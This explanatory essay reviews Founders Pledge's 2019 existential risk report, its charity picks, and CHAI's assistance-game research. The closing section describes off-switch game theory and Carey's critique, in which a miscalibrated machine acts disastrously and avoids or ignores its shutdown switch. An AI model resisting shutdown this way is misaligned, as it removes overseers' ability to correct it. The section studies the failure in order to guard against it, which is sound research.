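# The Founders Pledge existential risk report and its charity recommendations

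## What the report was and the case it made

Founders Pledge is a London charity that asks entrepreneurs to give away part of the money they make from their companies and advises them on where to give it. It was formerly called Founders for Good, and the Charity Commission's *Founders Pledge Ltd* entry shows that it was registered in England and Wales on 15 June 2015. Members pledge a chosen percentage of their "future or current liquidity", as Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* (2020) puts it. This usually means money from selling their company, though some members pledge wealth they already hold. The minimum is 2%, and members commit about 7% on average. Because most of the money depends on a future sale, pledges far exceed gifts. Founders for Good's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2020* (2020) reports about $3.5 billion in pledges and a little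 over $13.5 million moved to 53 high-impact charities.

In 2019 Founders Pledge published *Safeguarding the future*, a report on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. John Halstead, a researcher at the charity, wrote the report. He had also written its guide to climate giving, *Climate change* (2018). In the 2019 report, Halstead addressed the charity's members directly, arguing that those who value future generations should make the survival of civilisation a top priority.

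Halstead announced the report on 28 March 2019, according to the *Founders Pledge* page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time). Halstead thought that the report contained little that was new, apart from some of the climate material, but that it might help to frame existential risk for people who had never met the ideas. Halstead also mentioned that members were showing quite a lot of interest. The report was therefore a digest of other people's research, written for rich newcomers who might act on it.

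### Which version is which

The version now online differs from the one members read in March 2019. The newsletter *Latest EA Updates for March 2019* (2019) lists three recommended charities: two biosecurity centres and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI (2019) announced the recommendation on 12 June. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, the short version on the charity's website, now has five recommendations, under a notice that the page "was last updated in 2019".

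That notice cannot be right. The page cites a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and points readers to a Climate Change Fund that Founders Pledge launched the same year. One of the five recommendations is Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, and Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* dates the earlier evaluation to November 2020. Clare and Goth (2020), in *Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University*, redid the write-up of one of the original three recommendations that December. Someone evidently revised the summary in late 2020 or afterwards and left the old notice in place. Founders Pledge's *Help humanity be prepared for when shit hits the fan* also refers to "our 2018 report on existential risks". Perhaps the research began in 2018, but the report was published in 2019.

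### The argument, step by step

Halstead begins with how long the future might be. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and civilisation could last for millions of years if things go well. Nearly all of whatever a member cares about would then lie in the future, and a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would prevent all of it.

To "value future generations" can mean wanting whoever lives later to live well, which is the ordinary motive for worrying about the climate. The argument depends on the stronger claim that it would be a great loss if those people never existed at all. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse because of all the lives that would never happen. Plenty of people don't share that judgement, and members who don't have much less reason to accept the argument's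 conclusion.

The report next argues that the danger now comes mostly from people. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years, which is evidence that natural risks are small. If natural causes had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving those 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion. The record proves somewhat less than it seems to, because nobody would be here to observe it if humanity had died out. No such record exists for nuclear weapons, which date from 1945, or for engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Halstead ties these newer risks to the growth in human power since the Industrial Revolution, which raised both living standards and the capacity for war.

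Founders Pledge next considers neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort a problem attracts for its size, and gives several reasons to expect it here. Prevention mainly benefits future generations, who can neither vote nor pay for it. No single country captures the whole benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The risks are unprecedented and individually unlikely, so politicians have little reason to think about them. People also feel much the same about a million deaths as about a hundred million, a bias psychologists call scope insensitivity. Founders Pledge concludes, in terms suited to its audience, that donors, like investors, do best in large, uncrowded markets.

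This last inference is weaker than the ones before it. Neglect explains why cheap opportunities might remain, but a problem can also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

### How much risk, and from what

Founders Pledge puts the total global catastrophic risk this century at "plausibly greater than 1 in 100". That figure covers worldwide disasters whether or not humanity could recover, while the argument from the size of the future concerns only those with no recovery. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at about 1 in 1,000.

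In a footnote, Founders Pledge mistakenly gives Ord's own estimate of total existential risk as around 1 in 12, citing his book, *The Precipice*. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes the book's figure for existential catastrophe by 2100 as "one in six: Russian roulette", and Ord puts the risk from AI alone at 10%, which is already more than 1 in 12. The wrong number may have come from a draft or a talk and remained when somebody updated the citation, though that is a guess. The error halves Ord's estimate but doesn't affect the report's own estimate of "greater than 1 in 100", which is consistent with either figure. It is also consistent with the median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100 that participants gave at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk in 2008. A minimum that low is easy for a newcomer to accept but less useful for working out what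 a donation is worth.

Founders Pledge ranked biotechnology and AI highest, above nuclear war and climate change. Scientists had already made a form of bird flu that could potentially pass between mammals and had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch, while the cost of synthesising genes had fallen by orders of magnitude. Making a catastrophic pathogen still took considerable expertise in 2019, but Founders Pledge worried that this expertise would spread and that biological weapons would be harder to control than nuclear ones because they are easier to obtain. The main way nuclear war could lead to catastrophe is nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sun and harvests fail for years. Scientists dispute how severe it would be, but Founders Pledge thought it premature to rule it out.

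The argument about AI is shorter and more abstract. Humans dominate the planet because of a slight advantage in intelligence over chimpanzees, and in building machines more capable than themselves they would give that advantage up. Researchers did not know how to make such machines share human interests, and even the narrow systems of the time often did what their designers had specified instead of what they wanted. An AI far ahead of the rest could also make one state unassailably powerful. Founders Pledge favoured three kinds of work in response:

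- building up a field of AI researchers who care about safety, so that a safety culture exists as the technology matures over the coming decades
- technical research in computer science
- governance, meaning research on how states and companies might coordinate, and advocacy to make governments aware of the problem

### Does the danger have to be temporary?

Thorstad's paper is the most useful test of this argument because he accepts nearly all of its premises, including that future people count as much as people alive today and that expected value is the right guide. He still finds that reducing existential risk may be worth far less than its advocates suppose.

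If every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, the expected value of the world's future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, that equals the value of only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. At 0.1%, it equals the value of nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later centuries unchanged, raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, whatever the level of risk.

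If risk stays at the report's floor of r = 1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Survival is worth a hundred centuries, so the gain is a tenth of one century's value. That is a lot of good by ordinary standards, but it doesn't depend on the millions of years humanity could have ahead. Those years count again if the danger is temporary. If risk vanishes after this century and 10,000 safe centuries follow, the same improvement gains 10 centuries' value, a hundred times as much.

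Thorstad tries several other ways to justify the larger number. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value. Thorstad calculates the 20% cases in every row except the last, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

| Assumption about later centuries | Risk now 1% a century | Risk now 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk and same value for ever | 0.1 | 0.1 |
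| Same risk, value grows in a straight line | 10 | 0.5 |
| Same risk, value grows with the square of time | 1,990 | 4.5 |
| Two dangerous centuries, then 0.1% risk | 1.0 | 16 |
| Fifty dangerous centuries, then 0.1% risk | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| No risk after this century, 10,000 centuries follow | 10 | 200 |

Thorstad addresses people who put the risk around 20%, and the objection is severe in that column. Even with generous growth, the gain stays below five centuries, and a long dangerous period eliminates it because humanity would be very unlikely to reach the safe period that follows. Founders Pledge committed itself only to a risk above 1%, and the objection is weaker in the left-hand column. A reader who takes 1% literally and expects later centuries to be vastly richer and more populous than this one can calculate a large gain without assuming that the danger ever passes. But this reply requires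 believing that the risk is fairly low and will stay low through centuries of new technology, which fits poorly with a report about how dangerous new technology is.

Founders Pledge gives members no argument that the danger will pass. If anything, its account of where the risk comes from suggests the opposite, because later technology will presumably be even more powerful. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this short on detail. A better argument comes from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies get less out of extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the worry about AI and pathogens is about technology, and that the model assumes societies allocate their resources optimally.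 The second objection is a particular problem for Founders Pledge, because its case for giving rests on the claim that governments systematically underspend on these risks. If they continue to underspend, the risk won't fall in the way the model predicts.

The objection has a gap of its own, because Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. Founders Pledge wrote of "managing the transition" to AI that surpasses humans, with an outcome that could be extremely good or extremely bad. If there is a single such transition, and it determines the outcome for a very long time, then the last row of the table is closer to the truth than the first. The 2019 case for AI work depends heavily on that claim, but Founders Pledge doesn't defend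 it in the summary.

Members got a rough figure for the risk but none for f, the share of that risk a donation would remove. Every number in the table assumes that f is a tenth, far more than any single charity could achieve. If f were a millionth, each number would be 100,000 times smaller.

### The case from the present generation alone

Carl Shulman, whom Founders Pledge thanked for comments on the report, later developed an argument with Thornley that leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley ask whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments already apply to road safety, would justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over the next hundred years. Assuming the risks are independent, the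 chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so an American alive today has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They reject the argument from the size of the future as a guide for democratic governments, partly because it would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Cost-benefit analysis does not require such sacrifices, but they argue that it still supports spending much more than governments do now.

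How much this helps the report's case depends on which risk estimate one believes. Starting the same calculation from the report's lower bound of 1% a century puts an individual's risk over a decade at about 0.06%, roughly half the risk from cars. Governments spend a lot of money on road safety, so a risk of that size isn't negligible, but it no longer stands out. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion relies on Ord's 10% estimate for AI, which they class among their most speculative estimates.

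Their argument also concerns government policy, which passes a cost-benefit test if its benefits to citizens exceed its costs. A Founders Pledge member choosing between charities wants to know which gift does the most good, and many gifts would pass a cost-benefit test without being the best choice. Halstead nevertheless came to make a similar argument. In *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report from 2022, he wrote that other catastrophic risks deserve priority over climate change even for someone who thinks only current generations matter, though he still thought the longer view was correct.

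### Six degrees and a hundred years

The 2019 report said that on current plans and policy there was "upwards of a 1 in 20 chance" of warming above 6°C. By 2022 Halstead had lowered this estimate substantially. *Climate change and longtermism* puts the chance of 6°C on current policy at "well below 1%", the chance of 4°C at around 5%, and the most likely warming at around 2.7°C.

Cheaper clean technology and stronger policy had made the worst emissions path unlikely, and climate scientists had narrowed their uncertainty about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide produces. Halstead also lowered the upper limit on future emissions. Some earlier work assumed 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon were left to burn, but estimates of how much people could extract run from 1 to 3 trillion. He struggled to get the risk of extinction from the direct effects of warming above 1 in 100,000,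 and his best guess for the indirect risk, mainly through war, was of the same order of magnitude.

This supports the report's ranking, which already had climate change near the bottom. It reflects poorly on the web page, which still gives the old figure and states that overall views "remain unchanged". Founders Pledge contradicts that figure in an article from around 2021 on the same site, which calls a 6°C path "quite unlikely" and gives about 3°C as the most likely outcome. Climate was the only area where Halstead had thought the report contained something new.

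The second forecast was that most surveyed AI researchers expected human-level AI "at some point in the next 100 years". This was a safe summary of opinion in 2019, but it gave a donor almost nothing to plan with. Later estimates are much more specific. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Shulman and Thornley cite, produced an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2042 when Halstead wrote in 2022. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could take over more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, and 73% named 2035 or earlier.

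These groups and their definitions differ, so the dates don't form a clean trend. People who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to work on its dangers and to be invited to such a meeting. In a broader survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Still, the AI safety leaders a charity like Founders Pledge would consult are now planning for powerful AI within about ten years.

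That affects which of the three kinds of AI work looks best. Founders Pledge had recommended field-building with "the coming decades" in mind, and had said technical research could be useful if advanced AI came sooner than expected. A student who began a doctorate on AI safety in 2019 would probably have finished by 2025, eight years before the 2033 median, while one who begins in 2026 may graduate a year or two before it.

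## How the charities were chosen

A member who accepted the argument still had to decide where to send the money. In the summary, Founders Pledge recommends five options:

- CHAI, the Berkeley centre for AI safety research
- the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, a think tank on biosecurity policy
- the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats
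- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank on technology and national security
- forecasting research led by Philip Tetlock, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania

The recommendations follow the report's ranking of the risks, which puts AI and engineered pathogens at the top. The report recommends the Nuclear Threat Initiative for its work on biology rather than its work on nuclear weapons.

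### How the list grew

The original three charities were CHAI and the two biosecurity groups. CSET was barely operating in March 2019. Its founding grant of $55 million over five years dates from that January, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference entry last edited in July 2022, lists CHAI as one of four organisations that Founders Pledge recommends. EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes CSET the same way, so the four are almost certainly the original three plus CSET. The CHAI entry also dates the full report to January 2019 and an update to December 2020, which suggests that CSET had been added to the recommendations by the end of 2020.

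Founders Pledge added Tetlock's research at about the same time or a little later. It evaluated the research in November 2020, and all five names appear in *The case for longtermism and safeguarding the future*, an undated Founders Pledge article from before the charity launched its long-term investment fund in November 2021. The forum's editors may have listed only four because Tetlock's lab isn't an organisation in its own right, or they may have missed the addition.

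### Whose judgement it was

Founders Pledge chose the charities with help from Open Philanthropy, whose current and former staff it thanks for their expertise and background research. At the time, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the world's largest grant-maker on global catastrophic risk. The recommendation pages for individual charities share the wording "Open Philanthropy, our research partner, recommends", followed by the charity's name. This wording appears on CHAI's page, in Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and, for a university group outside the five, in its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

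CHAI shows how this worked. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, whose present version dates from late 2020 or later, cites the dozens of papers that CHAI's staff, students and affiliates had published since 2016, including three at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. CHAI was also training new researchers, with about seven interns a year and funding for 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21. Its alumni had gone on to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Russell had brought the subject to the public through a popular book, a TED talk and *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons with more than 70 million views. He had also co-written the leading AI textbook, and Founders Pledge thought such standing was especially valuable in a field that many academics still regarded with suspicion.

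This is decent evidence that CHAI was productive and well regarded, but a donor can't tell from it what another $100,000 would do. Founders Pledge doesn't estimate impact per dollar, give CHAI's budget, or say how much more money the centre could use. The only unit cost on the page is about $1,000 per person for the annual workshop.

The missing budget is harder to excuse than the missing impact estimate, which nobody had a credible way to produce. An earlier version of the page may have included more on the budget, because Founders Pledge mentions the potential to open branches at other universities, "as discussed above", but the page doesn't discuss this earlier.

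### What Open Philanthropy's staff had written

Founders Pledge names Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, as "the expert we defer to in this area". The footnote cites Open Philanthropy's 2017 suggestions for individual donors in support of a fairly modest claim, that there was some evidence CHAI was helping the technical safety field to grow. Dewey had written almost exactly that. His evidence was a CHAI paper that NeurIPS had picked for an oral presentation, and reports from CHAI's researchers that many applicants to Berkeley's AI doctoral programme were mentioning safety.

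The larger claim, that Open Philanthropy recommends CHAI as one of the highest-impact organisations working on AI alignment, has no footnote and goes well beyond the 2017 document. In that document, staff offered "reasonably strong options" and warned readers not to take them as outright recommendations. Dewey listed five options for AI: CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund (a pooled fund managed by his colleague Nick Beckstead), a donor lottery that could pay for academic research, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He gave his own long-term donations to the Long-Term Future Fund. He explained that he spent his time on how Open Philanthropy should use its money, which he thought "a very different question" from how an individual should. He encouraged donors to investigate for themselves and read arguments from many people.

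Later editions added no support for the claim. The 2018 suggestions from Open Philanthropy have no section on AI and don't mention CHAI. In them, Luke Muehlhauser, who also investigated the CSET grant, wrote that several of the best opportunities from earlier years now had less room for more funding, meaning they could put less extra money to good use. This was partly because Open Philanthropy had funded them. He was writing about the fields he knew best, including AI safety, and didn't name the opportunities. His own donations went to small one-off needs, pooled funds and a donor lottery.

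*Open Philanthropy Staff* (Gertler, 2019) reposted the introduction to the following year's edition, which added the caveat that the suggestions came from individual staff and did not necessarily represent the institution's view. About a year later, Founders Pledge was still attributing its recommendation to the institution.

The sentence about CHAI may still be true. Founders Pledge had access to unpublished research, and someone at Open Philanthropy may well have expressed a stronger view in private. Open Philanthropy had also given CHAI more than $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum, and it is unlikely to have given that much to a centre it thought mediocre. But a member who followed the footnote would have found a tentative suggestion and a warning not to rely on it too heavily.

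### What a $100,000 gift would add

The relevant measure for a donor is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. CHAI's finances allow a rough estimate of this. At the end of 2018, an independent reviewer of AI safety research estimated CHAI's 2019 budget at about $3 million. Using financial details from CHAI, the reviewer also estimated that it had about two years' expenses in reserve, including grants promised but not yet paid.

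Suppose first that a member gives $100,000 and Open Philanthropy's grants stay as they are. CHAI then has $100,000 more, which is about 3% of its annual budget and slightly more than the May 2019 workshop would have cost at $1,000 for each of its 85 attendees. But CHAI already had about $6 million in hand or on the way, so it didn't need the gift for anything it had planned for 2019 or 2020. The gift would either let CHAI expand sooner or stay in the reserve and pay for 12 days of work some time in 2021. Expanding sooner is quite plausible for a university centre, because taking on a doctoral student means committing several years of money at once.

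Open Philanthropy might notice the extra money when CHAI's grant comes up for renewal and give less. If it cuts the grant by the full $100,000, CHAI ends up with the same amount it would have had without the member's donation. The member has in effect given the money to Open Philanthropy, which spends it on its next priority.

More generally, let G be the gift in dollars, c the share of it that Open Philanthropy offsets by giving CHAI less, and w the good a dollar does in Open Philanthropy's next-best use, relative to a dollar at CHAI. The gift then does as much good as G × (1 − c + cw) dollars at CHAI. The table sets w to one half only as an illustration.

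| Open Philanthropy's response | Extra money for CHAI | Money freed for other grants | Worth of the gift, in dollars to CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Cuts its grant by half the gift | $50,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Cuts its grant by the whole gift | $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If Open Philanthropy's other options are as good as CHAI, w is 1 and the cut loses no value. A member who trusts Open Philanthropy enough to follow its advice shouldn't mind much that the money has gone to its other grants. But the member might reasonably ask why Founders Pledge presented the gift as a way to help CHAI in particular.

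An outsider would find it very hard to tell which row of the table is right. The EA Forum's entry lists $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and about $900,000 from two other funders. If Open Philanthropy gave 0.6% less in total, that would cancel out the whole gift, and nobody would notice the change among grants of that size.

The Center for Health Security looked like a better prospect on this count, because Open Philanthropy had a stated reason not to cut its grant if a new donor appeared. It had deliberately left a funding gap, thinking the centre would be stronger with more funders. Jaime Yassif, who wrote the biosecurity section of the 2017 suggestions, reported that Open Philanthropy covered about 75% of the centre's budget and the US government most of the rest. Yassif estimated that the centre could use another $500,000 a year, so a gift of $100,000 would have filled a fifth of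 one year's gap. If Open Philanthropy had kept strictly to a 75% share, the gift would also have made room for another $300,000 from Open Philanthropy, though Yassif did not promise this.

Yassif's other suggestion, a new biosecurity initiative at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, had even more room for funding. It had very limited funds and could absorb at least $1–2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy had not yet considered a broad grant. Founders Pledge left it off the list, perhaps rightly, since Yassif considered the Johns Hopkins centre among the best organisations to support and had no specifics about Stanford's planned projects. But the summary doesn't compare the two, which is the comparison a donor interested in counterfactual impact would most want to see.

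CSET needed a member's money least. Its founding grant was $11 million a year, so a $100,000 donation would have added less than 1%. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had increased that grant by more than $50 million by July 2022.

### The case for deferring, and against it

Founders Pledge had good reasons to ask Open Philanthropy's staff. They investigated grants for a living, could ask charities about unpublished finances and plans, and followed the results. Founders Pledge was a much smaller operation that also advised on climate change and other causes. A few months of its own research into AI safety would probably have produced a worse answer than asking people who had spent years on the subject. Dewey similarly gave his own money to Beckstead's fund because he thought that money goes further when someone with time and experience hands it out in larger amounts.

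That example also shows how selective the deference was. Founders Pledge took Dewey's word on how CHAI was doing but reached its own conclusion about where members should give. Someone who deferred to him on both points would more naturally have chosen the fund, or at least considered it. This objection is somewhat weaker because members tend to be richer than the donors Dewey had in mind. He treated large gifts to CHAI separately and suggested that anyone planning one contact the centre directly.

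A more general problem is that a big funder's approval is evidence both that a charity is good and that it has less need of other donors. The more highly Open Philanthropy thinks of a charity, the more of the charity's budget it is likely to cover. Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged this, explaining that they often filled a whole funding gap with a single grant and were suggesting only organisations where they had not. A donor adviser can allow for this by asking each charity what it would do with more money and publishing the answer. Founders Pledge didn't do so on CHAI's page.

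Open Philanthropy was also funding Founders Pledge. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* records three grants totalling $5,222,653, following $1,032,947 in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.5 million in December 2020, bringing the total to about $7.8 million. Founders Pledge disclosed "several unrelated grants" next to its recommendations but did not give the amounts.

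The grants were unrelated in that they paid for general running costs. But Open Philanthropy hoped they would help members to give "thoughtfully and impactfully", so it cared where the money went, and Beckstead, whose fund was Dewey's own choice, investigated the 2018 award. Nothing suggests that the grants influenced the list, and Founders Pledge would very likely have trusted Open Philanthropy without them. Still, they make it unwise to treat the recommendation as an independent check on Open Philanthropy's judgement, because it would have been awkward for Founders Pledge to tell members that one of its funder's main AI grantees already had enough money.

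### What followed

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, soon added CHAI to its own recommended list because Founders Pledge had evaluated it. Giving What We Can's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* describes that evaluation as "highlighting its cost-effectiveness", although Founders Pledge had not estimated CHAI's cost-effectiveness. It also cites Open Philanthropy's funding as a good sign. Since Founders Pledge had relied on Open Philanthropy, this counted much of the same judgement twice.

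Giving What We Can later limited its list to charities backed by evaluators it had investigated and chosen to rely on. It removed CHAI under this rule, but it also removed Founders Pledge's own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, so the removal wasn't a judgment of CHAI's work. Donors can still give to CHAI through Giving What We Can's platform.

At least one of the five charities received a large sum through Founders Pledge. Founders for Good's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2021 lists £1,426,761 (roughly $2 million) to CHAI, out of about £32 million in grants. CHAI's share is around two-thirds of its estimated budget for 2019, and a gift of that size is much more likely than one of $100,000 to affect what other funders do. Another £1,160,244 went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups and was one of the routes Dewey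 had suggested for giving to CHAI. The accounts don't show how much of that money, if any, was for CHAI.

It's far from clear that the recommendation caused these gifts. In the same year, two Berkeley groups that weren't among the five also received money. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, got £1,949,733, and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, got £966,870. In 2020 the only AI safety group that Founders Pledge listed by name was MIRI, which got £686,199 and wasn't among the five either. One or two donors with their own connections in Berkeley could explain this pattern at least as well as the report.

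None of the other four recommendations is named in the figures for 2020, 2021 or 2022, and CHAI is named only in 2021. They may still have received a good deal of money, because in 2021 and 2022 Founders Pledge named only recipients of £645,000 or more and combined the rest. The combined amount was £10.6 million in 2021 and £32 million out of £41.3 million in 2022, the latter according to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*.

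Founders Pledge reports that its recommended charities across all causes received $24 million in 2021 and $26 million in 2022. According to its impact report for 2022, 136 members received tailored advice and followed 60% of the recommendations, and more than $21 million went to recommended charities as a result. Founders Pledge doesn't break these totals down by recipient, so it is unknown how much members gave to CSET, Tetlock's research or the two biosecurity groups.

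## What became of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Founders Pledge named three ways CHAI could reduce the risk from AI: research, building the field, and influencing policy and public opinion. CHAI's record is clearest on building the field. Its former students and fellows work at Google DeepMind, teach at several leading universities and run an AI safety organisation of their own. Russell became one of the best-known public voices on AI risk. The research is harder to judge. Its central idea has been fruitful as theory, but by 2025 it was not commonly used to train language models.

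### The assistance game

That idea is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined it. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises these probabilities as it observes the person's behaviour. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, the designer instead writes down an objective and the machine takes it as given.

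In one example from the paper, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, they would, working alone, make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that had only this choice to learn from would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, which loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that doing a task as efficiently as possible is often a poor way to teach it.

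Their other main result is that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. That problem is still hard, but much easier than the general problem for two players. Neither result is about switching a machine off.

### Why a machine would accept being switched off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) took up that question later the same year in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to allow it or press the off switch.

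Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If the person knows which case is true, deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot therefore gains 0.8 by leaving the switch alone. It needs no separate instruction to obey, since the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

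Now suppose the robot is wrongly certain that the action is worth +2. It also thinks the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten. It calculates that deferring is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and acting is worth 2, so it acts.

| Robot's choice | Value if unsure (60% chance of +2) | Value if certain of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.4 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 1.2 | 2 |
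| Defer to someone who errs one time in ten | 1.0 | 1.8 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, a robot that leans towards acting should defer as long as it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. The unsure robot would be wrong to act 40% of the time, so it should defer to anyone who errs less often than that. The certain robot sees no chance of being wrong, so it won't defer to anyone fallible. If the action is really worth −2, the certain robot takes it anyway, although the person would have stopped it nine times out of ten.

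A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more readily but accomplishes less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

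### How strong the proof is

Founders Pledge told members that CHAI had proved that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for the assistance game, produces systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans". "Necessarily" is too strong. The footnote cites "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", but the proof is in "The Off-Switch Game", which shows that the robot strictly prefers to defer if the person chooses rationally and the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. If the person is fallible, whether the robot defers depends on how the person's errors compare with the robot's uncertainty about the action.

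CHAI's own summaries were not much more careful. In the *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) wrote that machines built on these principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions", but he put no conditions on the claim that they allow people to switch them off.

Ryan Carey had published the main criticism before Founders Pledge made its recommendation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), which MIRI funded, examines the effect of a programming mistake in the part of the machine that represents what people might want. In Carey's example, a sign error in 10% of machines turns a possible loss of 50 into an apparent gain. Half the time, the person's preferences make the error harmless. In the remaining 5% of cases, the machine takes the disastrous action whatever anyone tells it, because the action looks good under every possibility it considers. These cases lower the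 average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the game can yield at best. Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Hard-coding the machine to obey the switch restores a positive result, 0.9 on average, but only if the machine can't avoid situations in which someone could press the switch. If it can, the faulty machine avoids them. Carey tried rewarding the machine for shutting down, but then even the sound version shut itself down. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would lose by shutting down worked when avoiding the switch carried a small penalty, but failed when avoiding it brought a small benefit.

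Russell and other Berkeley researchers had already proposed a safeguard against some errors of this kind. The machine would follow human suggestions for a trial period, check how well it had predicted them, and defer permanently if it had predicted badly. Carey replied that a machine unable to distinguish two actions could pass this test perfectly and then keep choosing the worse one. If the better action were shutting down, the machine would never obey an instruction to do so. Carey concluded that the theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button", but thought a small, separately verified shutdown module could probably fit within the same framework.

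The theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs are sound, so the objection doesn't refute it. The objection does show that the theorem helps least after the designers have made a serious mistake, which is when people most need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed such errors as a subject for future work. The nearest thing to a reply from CHAI seems to be *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, which Russell counts among the centre's outputs. Critch and Krueger accept Carey's point that a machine may still resist correction if its uncertainty has the wrong form.

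Later theory has mostly worked out the conditions in more detail. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to leave its switch alone. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, as the toddler's car illustrates.

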